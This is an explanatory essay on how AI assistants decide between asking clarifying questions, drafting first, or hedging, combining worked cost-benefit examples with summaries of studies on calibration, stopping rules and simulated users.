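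Language models can make errors of this kind. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to estimate how people in various countries had answered survey questions. Direct prompting gave distances of 0.32 to 0.42 between the estimated and actual answers, where 0 is a perfect estimate. The researchers then had one of the models, Mistral-7B, generate several viewpoints for each of several demographic groups. When all four models based their estimates on these viewpoints, the distances fell to between 0.27 and 0.29, still far from the perfect knowledge that Park and colleagues assume. Larger models may do better.

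The assistant also fixes the number of questions in advance, so it can't stop early based on the answers. With 40 preferences, equal clusters and p = 0.1, three questions give an expected utility of 32.5. If the assistant instead asks the third question only to break a tie between the first two answers, it asks 2.2 questions on average and expected utility rises to 33.2.

Finally, the model assumes that every question takes the same effort for every user, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Hidden differences in effort matter even when everyone wants the same output, and they matter more if they are correlated with unusual tastes. For instance, a user writing in a second language may be more likely to want something the assistant doesn't expect and also slower to answer. Extra questions meant to protect such users would then require the most effort from them.

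## Answering first and letting the user correct

Under the stopping rule, the assistant compares the value of asking with V(b), the value of acting now. So far, V(b) has mostly assumed that the user can only accept or reject the output. But a tenant who receives a letter with a mistake in it can usually reply "no, it's for both of us" and get a better one. This chance to correct the output makes acting now worth more than V(b), so the assistant should ask fewer questions.

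### The landlord letter as a draft

The landlord letter has two open yes/no details and is worth 10 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant guesses both and shows the tenant a draft. Correcting a wrong detail takes 3 units of effort, the same as answering a question, and a failed draft wastes r units of reading. On average, one of the two guesses is wrong, so corrections take 3 units. The draft fails three times in four, so the wasted reading averages 0.75r. The tenant ends up with a correct letter and a net value of

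10 − 3 − 0.75r = 7 − 0.75r

Asking both questions first leaves 4, so drafting without asking is better when r is below 4. Asking about one detail and then drafting leaves 5.5 − 0.5r, which is never the best of the three.

Drafting saves effort because the tenant has to mention only what is wrong. If an answer and a correction both take c units, the tenant on average avoids one answer and wastes 0.75r on reading, so drafting takes less effort if r is less than 4c/3. This condition is hard to meet when questions are easy. In the product search study by Zou and colleagues, people took about 7.1 seconds to click an answer. If c is 7.1 seconds, a failed draft has to take less than 9.5 seconds to read, and most letters take longer.

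Drafting first therefore makes sense mainly when a question takes real thought to answer, or when the assistant guesses well. If the assistant is 90% sure of each detail, the draft needs correcting only 19% of the time, with 0.2 corrections on average. The limit on reading time then rises from 9.5 seconds to about 67.

A draft also lets the tenant see how close the assistant came before deciding how much effort to make. At 7 units per answer, asking both questions would leave the tenant with −4. With a draft, a tenant who finds one mistake can correct it and still gain 3, while a tenant who finds two can give up. The tenant's average gain is 4 − 0.75r, compared with 2.5 − 0.75r if the tenant couldn't correct mistakes.

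### Stated assumptions, alternatives and hedges

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants has three alternatives to asking: it can write one draft and state its assumptions, write several complete versions, or write a single hedged answer that covers several possibilities.

A note such as "I've assumed you're renewing and writing only for yourself" reduces wasted reading. Suppose a letter based on wrong assumptions takes 4 units to read and the note takes 0.5. The tenant reads the note every time but reads the letter only once the assumptions are right, so the net value is 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 instead of 4. The note also makes mistakes easier to spot.

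If the assistant writes all four possible letters, the tenant can read them until one fits and doesn't have to correct anything. The tenant reads 1.5 wrong letters on average, for a net value of 10 − 1.5r. The table compares this with the other options, including a single question that lists all four combinations and takes 3 units to answer. None of the drafts here comes with a note.

| Effort of reading a wrong letter (r) | Two questions | One four-option question | Draft, 3 per correction | Draft, 1 per correction | Four letters |
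|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Offering four versions works best when they are very short, such as subject lines for an email. A draft is best in the third row, where reading takes moderate effort and correcting is easier than answering. For longer texts, the four-option question is best. If correcting takes as much effort as answering, a draft without a note is never better than that question in this example. Writing every version also becomes impractical as the number of open details grows, since eight would require 256 letters.

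A hedged letter would be useless to the tenant, who can't send a landlord a letter that covers both renewing and leaving. Hedging works better for factual questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked several language models who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from several film and television versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only Edmund Gwenn, from the 1947 film. A reader who meant the 1994 remake would have to read a few extra lines but could find the answer in the list.

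In the same tests, Gemini's one-shot answers scored higher than those of assistants that asked questions first, which surprised the researchers. They point out that their scoring didn't penalise length. Deducting points for the reader's effort would have removed some of the long answers' lead.

### Long, slow and irreversible outputs

Drafting first becomes less useful as the output gets longer, because r rises, and as the user has to wait longer for it. If an assistant spends 20 minutes on a research report and then has to start again, the user loses those 20 minutes as well as the time spent reading. For work like this, the assistant can send the note of its assumptions before it starts. The user still has to mention only what is wrong, and no report is wasted, but the work can't begin until the user replies.

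Corrections are worth little once the assistant has done something it can't undo. Suppose the assistant emails the letter straight to the landlord, and a wrong letter loses the tenant 20 because it gives notice on a flat they wanted to keep. Acting on a guess then has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −12.5, compared with 4 for asking both questions and 7 − 0.75r for showing the tenant a draft before sending it. An assistant can often guess freely during the reversible part of a task and stop before taking any irreversible step.

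The value of drafting first also depends on whether users notice mistakes. In the smart lock experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who got no questions accepted 39% of faulty recommendations unchanged. Suppose the tenant notices each wrong detail 60% of the time. They then get a correct letter 64% of the time and spend 1.8 units on corrections, for a net value of 4.6 before subtracting wasted reading. Drafting now beats asking both questions only if r is below about 1.2, instead of 4. If sending a wrong letter also loses the tenant 2 units, asking is better no matter how quickly they read.

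Some mistakes are easier to miss than others. A tenant who is moving out will probably notice if a letter asks to renew, but may not notice if it leaves out the flatmate. The assistant could therefore guess whether the tenant wants to renew and ask about the flatmate. Users still need to check the result after answering questions, but in the smart lock experiment, people who had answered questions checked less.

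### How GPT-4 handled vague requests

In 2024, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, sorted chatbots' replies into types. Their example is a user who asks whether an outfit is appropriate for an event. A chatbot can:

- refuse to answer
- answer directly, by saying that it is
- hedge, by going through dress codes, fabrics and colours
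- clarify, by asking up to three questions
- interrogate, by asking more than three

The researchers used a language model to label 600 real requests to chatbots, and it labeled more than 23% as missing something essential. GPT-4 usually answered even these directly. Like Zhang, Knox and Choi, the researchers suspect that this comes from training on ratings of single replies, and they add that annotators may prefer longer answers than users do.

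A follow-up experiment tested whether asking would have worked better. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. When the request was very vague, GPT-4 recommended more suitable films if it asked questions first. Hedging did worse than answering directly, because the score was an average over every film on the list. Clarifying replies were the shortest on average. Direct answers to very vague requests were the longest, since GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra films.

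These results may overstate how well asking works in practice. The test ended as soon as GPT-4 recommended anything, so it compared asking with a final guess, not with a draft the user could correct. The simulated user also answered every question about a requirement, and Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not.

One study found that GPT-4 did better on vague requests when instructed to ask about important factors only if the user hadn't specified them. But with very vague requests, this instruction often led it to ask more than three questions. Choosing the type of reply that had worked best for the five most similar past requests did slightly better than the fixed instruction.

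Newer models don't all behave like GPT-4. In the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini asked for little clarification under ordinary prompting and very little when it reasoned for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when users could correct its answers, which is sensible if corrections take little effort. By contrast, on the MultiVerse benchmark described in the first section, assistants consulted the user in about half to nearly all of the tasks that omitted information.

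### Planning for corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' own assistant, REVOIR, takes possible corrections into account when it decides whether to ask. A language model first lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation, and the assistant turns these scores into probabilities. The model then drafts an answer and five possible questions. For each possible meaning, it predicts how the user would reply and how good the next answer would be. The value of answering now is roughly

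value of the answer + P(correction) × (value after a correction − effort of correcting)

REVOIR asks a question only if its expected value, minus the effort involved, is higher than that of answering first. It estimates P(correction) as one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. For the landlord letter, this gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which equals the draft's actual failure rate. Correcting a failed draft takes 4 units of effort on average, because some contain two mistakes. The formula gives 2.5 + 0.75 × (10 − 4) = 7, the same as the earlier calculation if reading takes no effort.

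The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user who knew the intended meaning and could accept or correct each answer. Another version chose questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, rather than by how much they would improve the answer. The table shows each version's best result with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and three comparisons. Scores run from 0 to 1.

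| Method | Questions | Corrections | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.57 |
| Rival that reduces uncertainty | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary prompting with reasoning | 4.5 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| One answer, no clarification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Rewording the correct answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

REVOIR needed about half as many clarifications as the competing method for nearly the same score. The last two rows show that the scores had little room to vary, so the 0.01 gap is small but not trivial. With a tighter limit on message length, REVOIR still scored 0.56 with one question and 1.25 corrections on average.

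The researchers tested REVOIR with seven limits on message length. With six of them, it used fewer clarifications in total when users could correct its first answer than when that answer was final. With the tightest limit, the number of questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but corrections brought the total to 2.2. The other methods used more clarifications when users could correct them.

The totals count a correction as equal to an answer to a clarifying question and leave out the user's effort in reading the failed response first. That omission matters little for a short factual response but would matter a great deal for a report.

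The simulated user may also have been stricter than real people. Human annotators who knew what the user had meant read 89 of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user's verdict on the final answer in 72 of them. The simulated user rejected 18 of the answers, but the annotators would have accepted 10 of those. Six of the rejected answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. Real users might therefore correct fewer answers and keep more wrong ones than the simulated user did.

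REVOIR also did well when users couldn't correct it. In a simulated kitchen, it had to cook for people with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk, and ask all its questions before it started. With examples of other users' preferences to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

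### What companies tell their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its assistants should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024. That wording doesn't specify when a question is necessary.

OpenAI (2025) gave more detailed advice in the October 2025 version. When a request is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that holds up under several readings or make "a safe guess", state its assumptions and ask questions where needed. This is close to drafting first and suits short outputs that users can easily correct. When the assistant acts for the user, it should be more cautious and try to minimise "expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects an assistant in this position to fill in details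 itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions.

In one example from the 2025 version, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. The assistant lists its plan, including the dates, a $4,000 budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The user can settle several details with one reply. In another example, a user wants to delete old promotional emails, and the assistant offers to archive them instead, so a wrong guess does little harm because the user can recover the messages.

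The 2025 version also warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. Confirmations would then take time without catching mistakes. It also counts the user's time among the possible side effects of generating text. That is a reason to avoid long guesses, but the document doesn't turn it into a rule about when to draft and when to ask.

OpenAI published a newer version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the new version, the assistant should cover every possible meaning of an ambiguous question where it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. Covering every meaning works for the question about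 Santa, but it would produce long and unhelpful answers if many details were open.

The update also lets users explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which they couldn't do before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it lets users who find questions a burden accept more risk, much as LookOut's users could set their own thresholds. But users can make that choice sensibly only if they understand what the assistant might do wrong, and other people may bear some of the harm.

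Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its assistant, Claude. The constitution places more emphasis on character and virtue, which presumably leaves the assistant more room to judge when to ask a clarifying question.

The 2025 Model Spec also told the assistant to assume that users have goals "similar to an average, reasonable human being". If the assistant drafts first this way, people with unusual tastes will have to make most of the corrections. In the itinerary example from the previous section, the default got almost all of a minority traveller's ten preferences wrong. But the assistant could infer which kind of trip the traveller wants from a single reply, such as "make it cheaper", and this could reduce the average number of wrong guesses from 9.5 to 0.5.

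## Stopping rules tested on language models

To use a stopping rule, an assistant needs a probability for each thing the user might mean and a value for each output it could produce. A language model has to estimate these numbers from the conversation, and the rule works only as well as the estimates.

### Running the one-step rule

The assistant that Dong and colleagues built follows the one-step rule, so it asks only if the next question alone is worth more than its price. The language model needs no extra training, because the assistant gets each number by prompting it. In a game where the user has picked one of 100 animals, a turn goes like this:

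1. The model proposes five yes/no questions, such as whether the animal is a mammal.
2. It estimates the probability of each animal from the answers so far. The highest probability, multiplied by the value of a correct guess, is V(b), the value of guessing now.
3. It predicts how the user would answer each question if each animal were the right one. This gives the probability of a yes and of a no.
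4. The assistant adds an imagined answer to the conversation and has the model estimate all the probabilities again. This gives the value of guessing after that answer.
5. The assistant averages these values over the possible answers, then subtracts V(b) and the price c. It asks the question with the highest result, or guesses if no result is above zero.

The researchers ran the assistant on GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash in four tasks. In the first, the animal game, a correct guess is worth 1. In the second, a medical version of the game, the assistant reads a real patient's messages and picks one of 15 conditions, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. In the third, it sees five of a user's past flight choices and predicts which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shops online from requests missing details such as size or colour, and GPT-4o scores the purchase from 0 to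 1.

Dong and colleagues compared the rule with four other policies. One never asked, and another asked a fixed number of questions. A third asked until the model's stated confidence in its best guess reached a threshold. The fourth was an instruction to the model to stop when it had enough information. The researchers tried several numbers of questions and several thresholds, and compared the rule with whichever setting did best at each penalty for asking. This favours the other policies, since a deployed assistant can't choose its setting after seeing the results.

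The table shows the scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash on the animal and medical games combined.

| Price per question | One-step rule | Best rival | What the best rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

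The rule did best at the three lowest prices. The best of the other rules varied with the price, which supports the argument that a threshold or a fixed number of questions needs retuning whenever the price changes.

The size of the rule's lead is less certain, because the paper's appendix gives different scores for the same model and task. The lead there is 1.42 at a price of 0.01 and 0.26 at 0.05, instead of 0.34 and 1.36. The appendix has 12 comparisons, covering both models at these two prices and counting the two games as one task. The rule beat every rival in seven, tied for first in two and narrowly lost in three.

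### Losing to an assistant that never asks

The last row of the table is the most revealing, because a one-step rule with accurate beliefs can't do worse on average than never asking. The rule asks each question only if asking and then acting has a higher expected value than acting now, even after subtracting the penalty for asking. Bad luck could produce a low score in a small test, but a score of −0.96 suggests that the model's estimates of its questions' value were too high.

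The appendix shows the same problem with a smaller penalty of 0.05 per question. Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions in each animal game and guessed right 15% of the time, for a net value of 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, compared with 0.01 for guessing at once. The combined score hides this loss because seven medical questions raised the accuracy of the diagnosis from 6% to 50%, a gain worth 4.4, for a total penalty of 0.35.

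The errors can be large. In one of the paper's example games, the model estimated the value of its first question, whether the animal was a mammal, at 0.26. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a yes/no answer can raise the chance of a correct guess from 1% to at most 2%, so the question is worth no more than 0.01. With accurate probabilities, a model following the one-step rule wouldn't ask it at any per-question penalty in the table.

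In this game, though, never asking is a poor plan. Splitting the remaining animals as evenly as possible identifies the right one in 6.7 questions on average, for a net value of 0.66 when each question deducts 0.05. The one-step rule doesn't capture this because it counts only the benefit of the next answer. With the same deduction, GPT-4.1 asked 11.5 questions per game, guessed right 74% of the time and netted 0.17. It must have overvalued its early questions too, and so continued past the point where the rule should have stopped. The rule's good scores when deductions are small are therefore only weak evidence that it values questions correctly. GPT-4.1 asked barely more questions, 11.8 per game, when each one deducted a fifth as much.

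### Are the beliefs calibrated?

A model is **calibrated** if the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Dong and colleagues compared the probability of the model's top guess with how often that guess was right. They found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals and less so on diagnoses, perhaps because symptoms don't reliably identify a disease.

This can be consistent with a first question valued at 0.26, because the check covers only the model's current beliefs, while the value of a question also depends on how the model predicts those beliefs will change. In the example game, the model predicted that the first answer would make its best guess much more reliable. After the user answered, its confidence in that guess, measured with a separate prompt, was 5%.

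The fourth step of the method allows this kind of error. In Sims's model, the agent's possible later beliefs must average out to its current belief, but a language model that estimates its beliefs from scratch after each imagined answer can violate this condition.

In the email example from the first section, the assistant believes there is a 70% chance that the user wants a long email, and the right style is worth 6 and the wrong one 2. Suppose it considers asking an irrelevant question and raises the probability to 85% after imagining either answer, perhaps because a longer conversation looks more informative. The expected utility then appears to rise from 4.8 to 5.4, which gives a value of 0.6 to a question that reveals nothing. A designer could catch some of these errors by checking whether the imagined beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the original 70%.

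### Asking whenever the assistant is unsure

A simpler policy is to ask until the assistant is sure enough, but how sure it should be depends on the stakes. Suppose one question would settle what the user wants, and the output is worth U if it is right and 0 otherwise. An assistant that would be right with probability p gains U(1 − p) by asking, so it should ask if

p < 1 − c/U

With a penalty of 0.05 per question, this means the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure when correctly naming an animal is worth 1, or at least 99.5% sure when a correct diagnosis is worth 10, so no single confidence threshold suits both tasks.

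Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two conversations. With a threshold of 90%, the assistant asked 17 questions about an animal it could have named after eight. With the same threshold, it stopped after nine questions about a patient and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. With the one-step rule, it stopped after eight questions about the animal, but asked 13 about the patient and correctly diagnosed constipation. The researchers chose these examples to make their point, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

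In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) measure uncertainty about the user's meaning instead of confidence in the answer. Their method has a language model write a clarifying question and then answer it ten times as different users might. It groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated answers meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits.

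This separates uncertainty about what the user meant from uncertainty about the answer. If an assistant doesn't know how many awards Houston won, asking the user what they meant won't help. Even when Zhang and Choi supplied a clarification for every factual question, GPT-3's accuracy rose only from 52% to 62%. On a translation task, clarifications made the Llama 2 models less accurate.

Their method ranks requests by entropy and has the assistant ask about a set share of them, such as the top 30%, rather than using a price. This resembles the fixed-capacity version of Sims's model because the assistant asks just as often if the stakes double.

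On GPT-3, asking about the most uncertain 30% of factual questions gave 49% of the improvement that came from asking about all of them. On the smaller Llama 2 model, it gave 26%, which is worse than choosing at random. Across all the tests, the method ranked a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models are several years old, so newer ones may do better.

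Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR, their assistant from the previous section, with an entropy threshold. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the threshold and the rival that reduces uncertainty nearly matched REVOIR's accuracy but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The difference was larger on the small Llama-3.1-8B model when users could correct the first answer. With its tightest limit on message length, REVOIR asked one question and scored 0.56 out of 1, while the threshold method asked an average of 9.9 questions and scored 0.54. In the simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied about half of users' hidden preferences without any examples to learn from. A policy that always asked did about as well but asked 11 times as many questions.

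### Putting the price in the prompt

Designers could avoid these calculations if a language model could decide whether to ask a question based on a stated penalty. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, using Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. The prompt gave two penalties, one per question (0, 2 or 20 points) and one per word of the final answer (0.1, 0.7 or 5 points). The assistant could answer directly, cover several meanings or first ask one question. Its reward was the accuracy of the answer, from 0 to 100, minus both penalties.

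Without training, the model responded badly to the penalty for asking. On factual questions, it asked more often as the penalty rose. When it reasoned in writing first, the penalty didn't affect how often it asked.

The researchers then trained it through self-play, with a second copy of the model as the user. They generated 192 conversations per query at various penalties. For each pair of penalties, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the query's possible meanings, and trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. They repeated the process three times. The table shows average rewards on ambiguous queries.

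| Policy | Factual questions | Questions about financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with prices in the prompt | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Untrained, with written reasoning | −20.1 | 33.0 |
| Always answer directly | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 45.5 |
| Trained by self-play | 6.6 | 54.3 |

After training, the assistant asked clarifying questions less often as the penalty for each question rose. At penalties not used in training, its rate of asking was between its rates at the nearest penalties that were used. It asked for clarification on 40% of the ambiguous factual questions and 26% of the clear ones.

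Some of the improvement came from better questions and answers rather than better decisions about when to ask. On ambiguous factual questions, the trained assistant's accuracy was 19.9, compared with 16.3 for the untrained model when it always asked. Because the assistant could ask only one question, the test can't measure how well it would plan a series of them.

Larger and newer models also have trouble with stated penalties for seeking help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that they could answer alone or pass to an expert. A correct answer earned one point whoever supplied it. With the largest penalty for consulting the expert, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5, while a wrong answer of its own would have earned 0.

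Seven open models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases at this penalty. In a wider test of 46 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol, 16 did so more than half the time. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 points made four of the seven open models consult the expert 12 to 14 percentage points more often.

The seven models could nearly always tell which of two numbers was larger, but when they had to work out the better choice from the accuracies and the price, they were right only 59% to 69% of the time. When they were given the expected scores, this rose to between 83% and almost 100%. However, in a test of three models, adding the scores to the prompt made the models worse at answering the questions themselves.

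Moving the decision outside the model worked better. In another test, You and colleagues kept every answer the same and let a simple formula choose between the model and the expert. This scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The formula did just as well when it used a model's overall accuracy as when it used the model's confidence in each answer. Asking an expert for facts differs from asking a user what they want, but in both cases the assistant compares the expected gain from asking with the burden of asking.

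Pathak and Krishna (2026) reached similar conclusions in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* They tested six open models that had to work out why a simulated robot had failed at a task. A correct repair cost 1, a wrong one added 10, and asking a person cost 3. At these costs, a model should ask if its diagnoses are right less than 59% of the time. A fourfold change in the cost of a question did not affect how often the models asked, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs.

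Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built a system of this kind that sits between a language model and a robot and decides whether the robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The operator sets a loss for each mistake: 1 for asking about a clear instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. If an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should carry it out when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 83%. If it is either clear or unsafe, that probability must exceed 95%.

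The system estimates these probabilities by combining ten sampled judgements from the model with the model's ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is. Derner calibrated the combination on household instructions. On new household instructions, the system's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for models without the system, including one whose prompt stated the costs. In other settings, the system did significantly better in about half of the comparisons and never significantly worse.

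The ratings mattered because a system that relies only on the ten judgements assigns the same probability whenever they all agree, as they often do. For two of the six model versions tested, that probability was too low to justify acting, so the robot never carried out a clear instruction. Most of these decisions concern safety more than the user's wishes, but an assistant that asks clarifying questions and measures its confidence by sampling could fail in the same way.

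### Simulated users and assumed prices

In most of these tests, a program or a language model plays the user, usually with a full description of what the user wants. Real users tend to give less information. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated search user averaged 37.5 words per message, while real users averaged 12.8. Different prompts changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated users from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more polite than real ones and gave more specific information, creating an "easy mode" for assistants. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and all 24 simulators it tested on coding and writing.

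A simulated user who always answers fully and correctly makes questions look more valuable than they are, so an assistant tuned on such users would probably ask real people too many questions. Comparisons between policies are more trustworthy because every policy faces the same simulated user, though policies that ask more benefit more from the unrealistically good answers.

The penalties are also assumptions, and they determine which behaviour counts as correct. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, where models followed incomplete building instructions, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and each question lost 5. If one answer guarantees a correct structure, a model should ask only when it is less than 75% sure it can build correctly without asking. With a 2-point penalty per question, that threshold would be 90%. The researchers introduced the question penalty because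 the models had asked about almost every incomplete instruction when there was no penalty.

One way round this is to calculate the highest penalty per question at which asking would still have been worthwhile. In the shopping task that Dong and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 without asking. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it asked 1.74 questions on average and scored 0.61 before penalties, a gain of 0.04 per question. The gain was slightly smaller than the penalty, which again suggests that GPT-4.1 overvalued its questions. With a penalty of 0.01, it asked 1.2 more questions, which added less than 0.02 each.

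If exactly the right product is worth £10 more to a shopper than a useless one, the first questions were worth about 40p each and the later ones about 17p. The earlier estimate for the time it takes to click an answer was 2.4p, so even the later questions were worth asking if time were the only cost. They would stop being worthwhile if the interruption and the effort of thinking raised the cost of each answer to about 17p, roughly seven times the cost of the time alone.
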